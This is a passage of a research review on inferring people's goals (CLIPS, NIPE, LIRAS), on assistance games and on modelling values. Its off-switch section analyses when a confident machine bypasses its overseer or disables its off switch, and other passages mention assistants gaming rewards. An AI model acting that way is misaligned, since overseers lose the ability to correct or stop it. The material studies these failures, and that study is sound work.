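Suppose the person needs a red key to reach the yellow gem and a blue key to reach the green one. The language model might assign "Can you pass me the red key?" a probability of 0.01 as a wording of "hand over a red key", and 0.00001 as a wording of "hand over a blue key". Both probabilities are small because people can phrase any request in many ways. Only their ratio matters, and it favours the yellow gem by 1,000 to 1. If there are three red keys, the plan for reaching the yellow gem shows which one the person needs, since the sentence fits all three equally well.

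Bayes' rule combines this with the person's actions:

P(goal, plan | words and actions) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(person's actions | plan)

This formula leaves out the assistant's own actions because an assistant that had stood still so far would otherwise count that as evidence about the joint plan and conclude that the person had a goal that needed no help.

Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each possible goal by its probability. Suppose the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two, and the probability that they want the blue gem is 0.6 and the green gem 0.4. The first door leads to the blue gem in six steps but makes the green gem unreachable, which we can count as a cost of 50. The second leads to either gem in eight steps. The first door's expected cost is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 50 = 23.6 and the second's is 8, so CLIPS opens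 the second, although the first is better for the more likely goal. In one of the paper's test problems, CLIPS and most people favoured the door that kept two gems within reach.

### Setting the table

In another test problem, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The person doesn't say how many. CLIPS starts with 12 possible goals: a table set for one to four people, with plates alone, plates and cutlery, or plates, cutlery and bowls.

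The three plates make a table for one or two much less likely, and the words make plates alone less likely. That leaves tables for three or four, with or without bowls. Someone setting a table for four would still need another plate, and might have fetched it first or asked for it. If the probability of making this request now is 0.3 for someone setting a table for three and 0.1 for someone setting a table for four, the probability that the table is for three is 75 per cent.

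All the remaining goals require at least three forks and three knives, so the assistant can fetch those without knowing whether the person needs a fourth of each. Fetching the extra fork and knife might take four steps, and the probability that they are needed is 0.25. Fetching them would waste 0.75 × 4 = 3 steps on average, while stopping at three would leave the person with 0.25 × 4 = 1 step on average, so the assistant should stop at three.

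An assistant that follows the literal wording has no reason to bring three forks instead of one or four, and one that watches only the plates might not bring any cutlery.

### How well CLIPS performed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems, each with four gems, in a two-player version of the keys-and-gems game, and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals. For the game, they also asked 100 people to judge the player's goal and the best way to help. The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions, and with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images. The last two columns give correlations with people's average answers.

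| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Match on goals | Match on how to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

CLIPS gave the true goal about 2.6 times as much probability as GPT-4V did, and GPT-4V's probability was only slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing. But this is weak evidence of how well language models interpret requests, because CLIPS received an exact symbolic description of the map, while GPT-4V had to read the map from a picture. GPT-4V often misread it, naming objects that weren't there and overlooking which doors blocked which gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a language model might do much better if it were also given a symbolic description.

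Comparing CLIPS with versions that lack one source of evidence is more informative, because nothing else differs. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. The size of the benefit in ordinary life is less certain, because the researchers wrote the problems to cover ambiguous and incomplete instructions, where combining the evidence helps most.

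They also measured how quickly the assistant could help a simulated person reach their goal. In the game, plans were 26 to 68 per cent longer with the simpler methods than with CLIPS. The simulated person followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes, so the test doesn't show how well CLIPS would work with someone who gives instructions without having thought the task through. In the game, the researchers set the penalty for picking up a key at five for the person and one for the robot, which favours plans where the robot picks up the keys.

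CLIPS considers every goal and every command in turn, which would take too long in a real home. It also cannot ask a question when a request is unclear.

### Translating the rules of an unfamiliar game

The researchers wrote the rules of each CLIPS task by hand. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write the rules from a description in English. Each description was about a game show in which a contestant, Alice, tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy.

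The language model, GPT-3.5, translates the description into code sentence by sentence. Sentences about where things are become conditions on the map, and NIPE generates a map that satisfies them. Sentences about rules become definitions of what each action requires and changes, and sentences about Alice become a record of what she did. NIPE discards code that doesn't run and has GPT-3.5 translate again. It then infers Alice's goal by inverse planning.

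In some scenarios, a single sentence reverses the conclusion about what someone wants. Suppose the gold and silver trophies are behind green doors, the bronze is behind a red door, and Alice picks up a red key. She probably wants the bronze if keys open doors of their own colour, but the gold or the silver if they open only doors of a different colour.

Another scenario has no keys or doors. The gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. She walks four steps south, past the silver. NIPE's prior makes each trophy likely in proportion to one over its distance, so silver starts out more likely than bronze, at 1/3 to 1/5. But suppose she would walk past a trophy she wanted with probability 0.05, and keep going towards one further on with probability 0.7. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for bronze and 0.33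 × 0.05 ≈ 0.017 for silver, so bronze is now about eight times as likely. People and NIPE both favoured bronze, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked directly, favoured silver.

Across 18 scenarios, NIPE's answers correlated at 0.93 with the average judgements of 46 people, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did well when keys matched doors in colour, but its correlation was close to zero when the colours had to differ.

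The models date from 2023, and Ying and colleagues didn't ask them to reason step by step. NIPE's translator also had two or three worked examples from the same game, which the models answering directly did not have. Still, a version of GPT-3.5 that could barely answer the questions itself could translate them well enough for inverse planning to answer them. Translating a rule seems to have been much easier for the language model than working out what followed from it.

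### Building a new model for each situation

A more recent system, LIRAS, constructs models of both the situation and the person as it needs them. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave it written instructions and a series of images. It works in four stages:

1. A language model writes the rules of the environment as code.
2. It specifies what the person might want or believe, what they can see, and which actions might cost them effort. If they can see everything, it leaves beliefs out.
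3. The same model reads each image square by square and lists the objects in it. From the changes between images, LIRAS works out what the person did.
4. An extension of SIPS infers goals, beliefs, preferences and costs from those actions.

The prompt is the same for every task and contains a general tutorial and one toy example. The researchers tested LIRAS on 78 scenarios from the food-truck experiment and 47 in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. Another 80 scenarios came from the keys-and-gems game, some with altered rules, such as needing two keys for each door. A final 30 used a two-player version of that game, like the one in the CLIPS tests.

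Ying and colleagues report that LIRAS matched people's judgements better than every alternative they tested in every domain. The alternatives included GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, while LIRAS ran on a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. So in this family of games, the structured model's advantage over GPT-4V also held against these newer models. It may not hold against models released since o3, and LIRAS had help with the images, since it read them one square at a time.

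In one comparison, the researchers removed that advantage by letting Gemini build the same symbolic model of the situation, then asking it to estimate the answer itself without running Bayesian inference. Its answers matched people's significantly less well. For a language model of this size, then, having the right description of the situation was not enough to draw the right conclusions.

The instructions for all of these tasks specify what matters, but in everyday problems an assistant has to decide what to include. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) studies this with stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. The system prompts a language model for relevant background, such as the fact that stronger athletes tend to row faster, then for a diagram of what depends on what, and finally for a probabilistic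 program. At most stages it generates several candidates, and the language model scores them and keeps the best.

In the hardest of three experiments, the stories included extra details that other participants had suggested as things that would change their own predictions. The system matched people's judgements better than the same language model did alone, with or without step-by-step reasoning. But the same language model proposes the candidates and scores them, so a consideration it tends to overlook can be missing from every candidate without lowering any score.

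### Proposing hypotheses and predicting behaviour

Listing a person's possible reasons for choosing a lunch is harder than listing four gems. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) used a language model to write the list. In the main example, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one, sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses, including "prefers Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" and "chooses at random". It then estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis, and the method used Bayes' rule to combine these estimates into a probability for each hypothesis.

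The system gave the correct ranking of the three cuisines a probability of 48 per cent. GPT-4o gave it 1 per cent when asked directly and 12 per cent when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the system lowered the probability of that ranking to 0.3 per cent.

In a larger set of restaurant problems, the system's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a hand-written Bayesian model. Gelpí and colleagues did not collect human judgements on these problems, but they had human results for MMToM-QA, a test with 300 questions about people searching for things in an apartment. People answered 74 per cent correctly, the system 67.5 per cent and GPT-4 alone 34 per cent. On questions about people with false beliefs, the system answered only 47 per cent correctly, compared with 77 per cent for people and 43 per cent for GPT-4 alone.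 This is a serious gap for an assistant, since people often need help most when they have a false belief.

In a more open-ended test, another language model played an office worker who liked Thai and Indian food but ate something else at three of four meals, because of illness or a lack of options. The system gave a probability of 0.37 to the worker's actual preferences, and GPT-4o alone gave 0.05. Because the worker was simulated, the test doesn't show that the system can infer a real person's preferences.

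*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a person and a robot built a block structure together. Each saw only a picture of how the structure should look from their own side. To infer which of four possible pictures the person had, a recent small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted what the person would do with each one and compared the predictions with what the person did. The five participants needed an average of 5.2 steps, compared with 6.4 when the robot did not infer their picture. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the inference helped.

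These last two systems give the language model a much bigger role than CLIPS does. In CLIPS, the language model judges only how people phrase things, while an explicit planner predicts what they do. In the restaurant and robot systems, the language model also supplies the forward model. Bayes' rule still keeps the conclusions consistent with the predictions, but nobody has written down the account of human behaviour behind those predictions, so researchers can't correct it directly.

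### Where errors enter

If CLIPS fetches the wrong key, a developer can look up the probability it gave to each goal, the commands it considered, and the score it gave the sentence under each command. This usually narrows the mistake to one step. A language model that answers directly may explain its answer, but the explanation need not describe how it reached that answer.

Explicit probabilities also let an assistant act cautiously if they are calibrated, meaning that goals given a probability of 70 per cent turn out to be correct about 70 per cent of the time. A high correlation with people's ratings doesn't establish calibration, because people can be overconfident too. Further training on instructions or human preferences can make a language model's probabilities overconfident, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose models without it for CLIPS. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty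 as future work for the robot.

Gelpí and colleagues found that doing the arithmetic outside the language model helped some smaller models a lot but made no difference for GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested. This particular benefit may therefore shrink as models improve.

Translation errors are hard to catch because wrong code often runs without an error. If NIPE's translator wrote "same colour" where the description said "different colour", inverse planning would give the wrong trophy a high probability. NIPE uses a single translation, so its probabilities don't account for the chance that the translation is wrong. Suppose NIPE gives the bronze trophy a probability of 95 per cent, but the translation has a one in ten chance of being wrong, in which case a correct one would give bronze only 5 per cent. The probability should then be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86 per cent. CLIPS handles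 this uncertainty better because it considers every command that could have produced the sentence.

However, CLIPS can infer only the commands it can represent. Each command is a list of actions to take, so CLIPS cannot represent "don't touch the red key". The language model would assign that sentence a low probability under every command, but perhaps the highest under those that mention a red key, and the assistant might then fetch the key. Gelpí and colleagues' system has a similar weakness. It applies Bayes' rule to only 20 hypotheses about why someone chose a lunch, so it cannot infer a reason that is not among them.

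Language models can also introduce stereotypes. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a model may propose biased hypotheses or actions, with the greatest risk of harm to marginalised groups, although they did not measure how often this happens. Further evidence can outweigh a bias in the starting probabilities, but a bias in the predictions can grow as evidence accumulates. For example, if a language model makes every pause by an older user look twice as indicative of confusion as it is, five pauses inflate the odds of confusion by a factor of 32.

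Unusual phrasing doesn't affect the inference if it lowers a sentence's score equally under every plan, because the effect cancels out. Words that mean different things to different people can cause errors. In much of northern England, for example, "tea" can mean the evening meal. A language model might rate "I'm making the tea" as 50 times more likely from someone making a hot drink than from someone cooking, and an assistant that relied only on the words would fill the kettle. If the assistant also saw the person take out a roasting tin, an action 200 times more likely from someone cooking, the odds would be four to one in favour of a meal, assuming both plans were equally likely at first.

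## Acting to help when the person's goal is uncertain

An assistant that believes there is an 80% chance the person's goal is a meal still has to choose whether to heat the oven, fill the kettle or ask. The choice depends on both that probability and how much trouble a mistake or a question would cause.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this problem as a game for two players, a person and a machine. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It is a Markov decision process in which both players act and later rewards count for less. It adds

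- a set of possible values of θ, each describing something the person might want;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the machine's;
- a prior over starting states and values of θ, which both players know.

Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. The machine has to estimate it from what the person does.

In a simpler scheme, the machine would infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. After watching people get coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, it earns reward only when the person gets their coffee.

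The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the machine what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of someone who needs office supplies and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.48, the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.04. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, a machine that saw this would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It would make 90 staples, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the machine can infer that they value both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each gives a higher total reward whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

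Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can do as well using only the current state and the machine's probabilities for θ as they could using everything that has happened so far. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, like the one for the student and the food trucks, except that the hidden part is the person's goal. The game is then much easier to solve, but solving it exactly still takes too long for all but small problems.

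### Asking or acting

Suppose a wrong action loses 10 points, a question loses 2, and the answer always reveals the goal. If the assistant acts on a goal that has probability p, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p). At p = 0.7 this is 3, so the assistant should ask. Acting has the lower expected loss once p exceeds 0.8. In the kitchen example, the odds of four to one make p exactly 0.8, so the assistant could do either.

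If asking a question has a loss of 2 and the wrong action would delete someone's photographs, a loss of 1,000, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 99.8 per cent sure of the person's goal. Unreliable answers lower the threshold. For example, if the wrong action has a loss of only 10, there are two possible goals, and the person misreads the question one time in ten, relying on their answer adds an expected loss of 1. The total expected loss from asking is then 3, so the assistant should act without asking once it is more than 70 per cent sure.

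The value of a question is the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. This is zero if the same next step is best for every likely goal, such as boiling water when the person wants either tea or coffee.

Sometimes a question is worth asking only if the assistant can follow it with another. Suppose the probabilities are 70 per cent for tea and 15 per cent each for coffee and cocoa, and the assistant can ask only yes-or-no questions. Each question adds a loss of 2, and making the wrong drink adds 10. Making tea without asking has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the assistant asks "Do you want tea?" and guesses after a "no", the expected loss is 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5. If it asks a second question after a "no" instead of guessing, the expected loss falls to 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6. An assistant that plans only one question ahead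 would make tea without asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a whole conversation as an assistance game of this kind. The user can set how undesirable it is to read a question, write an answer or receive the wrong help, and either the user or the assistant can end the conversation. Once the designers have fixed a model of how users reply, choosing the assistant's questions becomes a planning problem.

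### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to study whether a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action whose value the person knows. It can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

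Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because they stop the action whenever it would do harm. If they make the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

Waiting is the better choice only when the person's error rate, ε, is below 0.4. A machine that estimates ε at 0.1 will wait, but one that estimates it at 0.5 will act, even if the person is equally reliable in both cases. Whether the machine accepts oversight therefore depends on its model of human error.

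Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or harmful. They then considered a person who follows the Boltzmann rule, and a machine whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

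Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision that overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting is therefore more valuable when the machine is less certain and the person's decisions depend more closely on the action's value. If the person decided by flipping a coin, π′ would be zero and waiting could only make the expected outcome worse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error.

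### When a confident machine stops deferring

A machine that becomes confident enough will act without waiting for the person. If the action in the example is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10ε, where ε is the probability that the person errs. Waiting is better only while 1 − p is greater than ε, meaning the machine is more likely to be wrong than the person. At p = 0.99, the machine would bypass someone who errs just 2 per cent of the time. An assistant that keeps learning about its user may well become that confident.

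Sometimes people would not want an AI system to let its user switch it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines good shutdown behaviour relative to particular circumstances, because different behaviour may be desirable in different ones.

But the toddler example assumes that the machine's confidence is justified. Suppose a programming error makes a machine 99 per cent sure that an action is good when it is good only 60 per cent of the time, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which errors in the reward function remove the incentive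 to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for machines that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works correctly, without requiring the machine's entire prior and reward function to be correct. He also found problems with simple ways of achieving this.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will obey shutdown requests if certain conditions hold. These include the machine knowing everything the person has observed and the person never requesting a shutdown unnecessarily. Both are hard to guarantee outside a formal model.

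Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the machine's uncertainty, its usefulness peaked where the uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond that point the machine deferred more but helped less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that a machine must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone when people are imperfect, but this does not show that uncertainty is sufficient. In the original game, the person's decision is also the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

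### Actions chosen to teach

In the off-switch game, the person responds to a proposal, but more often the person carries on with their task while the machine tries to work out how to help. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved this kind of game using a model of how people teach. The person acts pedagogically, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot interprets those actions pragmatically, much as the listener in the Rational Speech Act model interprets words.

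Let Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward the pair can expect if the person's goal is θ, the robot's current beliefs are b, and they take these two actions. The method combines four rules:

1. The person sees what the robot is starting to do, then chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ).
2. The robot uses that probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about θ.
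3. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected Q, given its beliefs.
4. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, given the robot's updated beliefs.

These rules are circular, because the person's choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on how the person chooses. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the choices and interpretations are consistent with each other. They find one for the last step of the task first, then work backwards.

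They tested the method in a simulated kitchen where a person makes soup or salad without telling the robot which. Both recipes need tomatoes and bread, but only salad needs spinach. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot starts by believing they want salad. When the person waits on the second turn, a robot using ordinary goal inference learns too little to change its belief. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

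With four possible recipes, the pair made the right dish this often:

| How the simulated person chooses | Ordinary inference | Teaching and pragmatic interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

The simulated people in the last column followed the method's equations, so the results show how well the method works if people teach in exactly this way. The people in the middle column ignored the robot's beliefs. The comparison therefore changes both the person and the robot, so it doesn't show how much making only the robot pragmatic would help.

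### People who don't know they are teaching

Real people may not know that a robot is interpreting their actions as lessons. If someone who wants salad pauses to answer the phone before adding the spinach, the pragmatic robot may start making soup.

A robot can interpret a person's actions literally, assuming the person is simply doing the task, or pragmatically, assuming the person is also teaching the robot. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that literal interpretation is more robust when the assumption is wrong. A literal robot responds in the best way to someone who isn't teaching, and someone who chooses actions to suit that robot will do at least as well. A robot that wrongly expects teaching has no such guarantee. In their experiments with human data, pragmatic interpretation was also sensitive to the assumption that the person was teaching.

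Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks. They have stacked two blocks, and each has one left to place. One shape, an L, needs one block on top and one at the side, and the other needs both at the side.

Suppose the person wants the other shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the L would do that half the time, so a literal robot raises the probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. The L is still more likely by its estimate, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have completed the L by placing its own at the side, so neither move gets the person the shape they want.

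A pragmatic robot assumes that someone who wanted the L would have put their block on top, because a block there could only mean the L. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign of the other shape, whichever shape it thought more likely beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in one step in any game where each goal has its own identifying action and taking that action carries no penalty. They argue that it gives people more control over the robot even if the robot's model of the person is inaccurate.

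More control doesn't guarantee better results, though. Suppose 80 per cent of people want the L and 20 per cent want the other shape. The literal robot always builds the L, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who teach. With people who don't, it gets the L wrong half the time, so it is right only 60 per cent of the time. It therefore does better than the literal robot only if more than half of its users teach. However, someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can learn to start with the top block next time, while no such adjustment works with the literal robot. The work had no human participants, so how quickly people would learn is unknown.

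There may also be several ways to teach. As Fisac and colleagues point out, pressing a blue button could mean "pick up the red object" if both players expected it to. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a pair could learn a convention over many rounds. The person changes habits rarely, while the assistant adapts quickly. Over enough rounds, the pair earns at least about 63 per cent of the reward from the best fixed convention. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Progress may be slow, since reducing the average shortfall to a tenth of its size could take roughly 10,000 times as many rounds. The guarantee requires the person to follow the algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after each round.

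### AssistanceZero

Most of these examples have only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger assistance game based on Minecraft, a video game where players build with blocks. The person has a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. The house fits in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine types of block. This allows more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The pair gains one point for each correct change to the grid and loses one for each wrong change.

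Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own changes helped slightly, but the researchers warn that an assistant trained this way might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at chess and Go. A neural network looks at everything both players have done and makes four estimates:

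- which actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come;
- which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house;
- what the person will do next.

During training, a search uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of actions and choose among them. AssistanceZero therefore learns to infer the goal from practice, without inverting a forward model, but it still needs a model of the person to practise with.

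Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build houses. Two were trained to earn as much reward as possible, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Both built far too fast, completing about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. Three others imitated all or some of 18 recordings of five people. They predicted single actions well, but their small errors added up, and they finished only 58 to 71 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95 per cent. The last three combined imitation with planning, and the one that Laidlaw and colleagues chose completed 44 per cent in five minutes and 91 per cent in 20. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst when tested with simulated people they had not trained with.

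They also trained two assistants by methods similar to those used for language models. One predicted the person's next actions and carried them out when it was confident, like software that completes code. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With a simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | Actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
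|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then each built a house five times, first for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, after someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove others like them.

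These results show that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals. They are weaker evidence that this approach is better than imitation, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine recordings of an expert, while AssistanceZero practised extensively in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, because that method was hard to apply to this game. The participants had a fixed blueprint and couldn't talk to the assistant, so the study doesn't cover people who change their minds or could explain what they want.

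### Training conversational assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. One model would play a person with a hidden task and talk with the assistant. Another model, with access to the task, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would therefore have a reason to ask questions. It would also have less reason to deceive the person, because the judge could still detect an unfinished task.

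Several groups now train assistants with simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a language model summarises what the user wanted in each of a set of real conversations, and only the simulated user receives this summary, not the assistant. The paper warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may not work well with real people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the simulated user both to write messages and to evaluate each reply from the user's point of view.

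An unrealistic simulated user can teach an assistant bad habits. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes one that was too cooperative. Whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything else it should know, the simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal. The assistant learned to repeat vague questions like this instead of working out what it needed to ask, so the researchers trained with a stricter simulated user.

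## Modelling norms and moral judgement among people who disagree

In an assistance game, the machine's only aim is to get its user what they want. If the user wants to be at the front of a queue and doesn't care about the people waiting, a perfect assistant of this kind would help them push in. An acceptable assistant also needs a model of the norms its user shares with other people, and of when people think breaking them is permissible.

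### What a ranking of preferences leaves out

One way to include everyone is to learn all their preferences and satisfy them as far as possible. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that relying on preferences in this way is a mistake even when only one person is involved.

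A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the person's reasons, so it gives little guidance about options they have never faced. A utility function also assumes that any two options are comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better. If they valued the two equally, adding $100 to one would make them prefer it, but it probably wouldn't. Preferences also change. People adapt to oppressive surroundings, or deliberately take up an art form so that they will come to appreciate it. An assistant that optimises for a person's current preferences may therefore manipulate their future ones.

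People also have values that they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. We can assume this about a stranger because it follows from wanting to stay healthy. He argues that most values are connected in this way, so a machine can infer them from other values as well as from actions. The value of an outcome o is

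V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference they believe o makes to the expected value of a further outcome x. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth −10 − (−30) = 20 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. An assistant that knows why she values it can predict that she would also want other protection against flu. One that has only recorded the 20 can't.

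De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. He leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone values smoking because they think it is harmless. His formula also gives every outcome a single number, so it can't represent the choice between poverty and political freedom any better than a utility function can.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for "thick" models of value, which would represent people's reasons and shared norms and would apply to institutions as well as AI systems. In one example, a user wants meaningful connection, but a recommender system records this as engagement, the company as daily active users and the market as quarterly revenue. A thick model would include what people think a real relationship consists of, so compulsive scrolling would be harder to mistake for one.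 The paper also criticises developers who write values as plain text, because a vague principle doesn't determine what to do in a new case. It acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

### The case for adding up preferences

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that researchers still use to defend preferences. Suppose that everyone's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI system's do too, and that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever every person does. Then it must be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities:

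U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A designer who rejects the sum has to give up one of these assumptions. Without the last one, the system would sometimes fail to prefer an option that everyone prefers.

Preferences also have a political advantage because they belong to the person. If a designer replaces them with what the person "really" values, somebody has to decide which desires count, and could abuse that power. Edelman and colleagues object that common ways of correcting preferences, such as ignoring choices made under addiction, bring in moral judgements from outside. But a thick model also needs such judgements to count love, but not a craving, as a value.

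Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. They doubt that the theorem's assumptions hold beyond such tasks, since real preferences are sometimes incomplete. The theorem also doesn't specify how much weight each person should get. If a late party is worth 10 to the host and −6 to a neighbour, it is acceptable under equal weights but not if the neighbour's weight is doubled. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial judge should imagine being equally likely to be any of the people affected. His argument still requires a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's.

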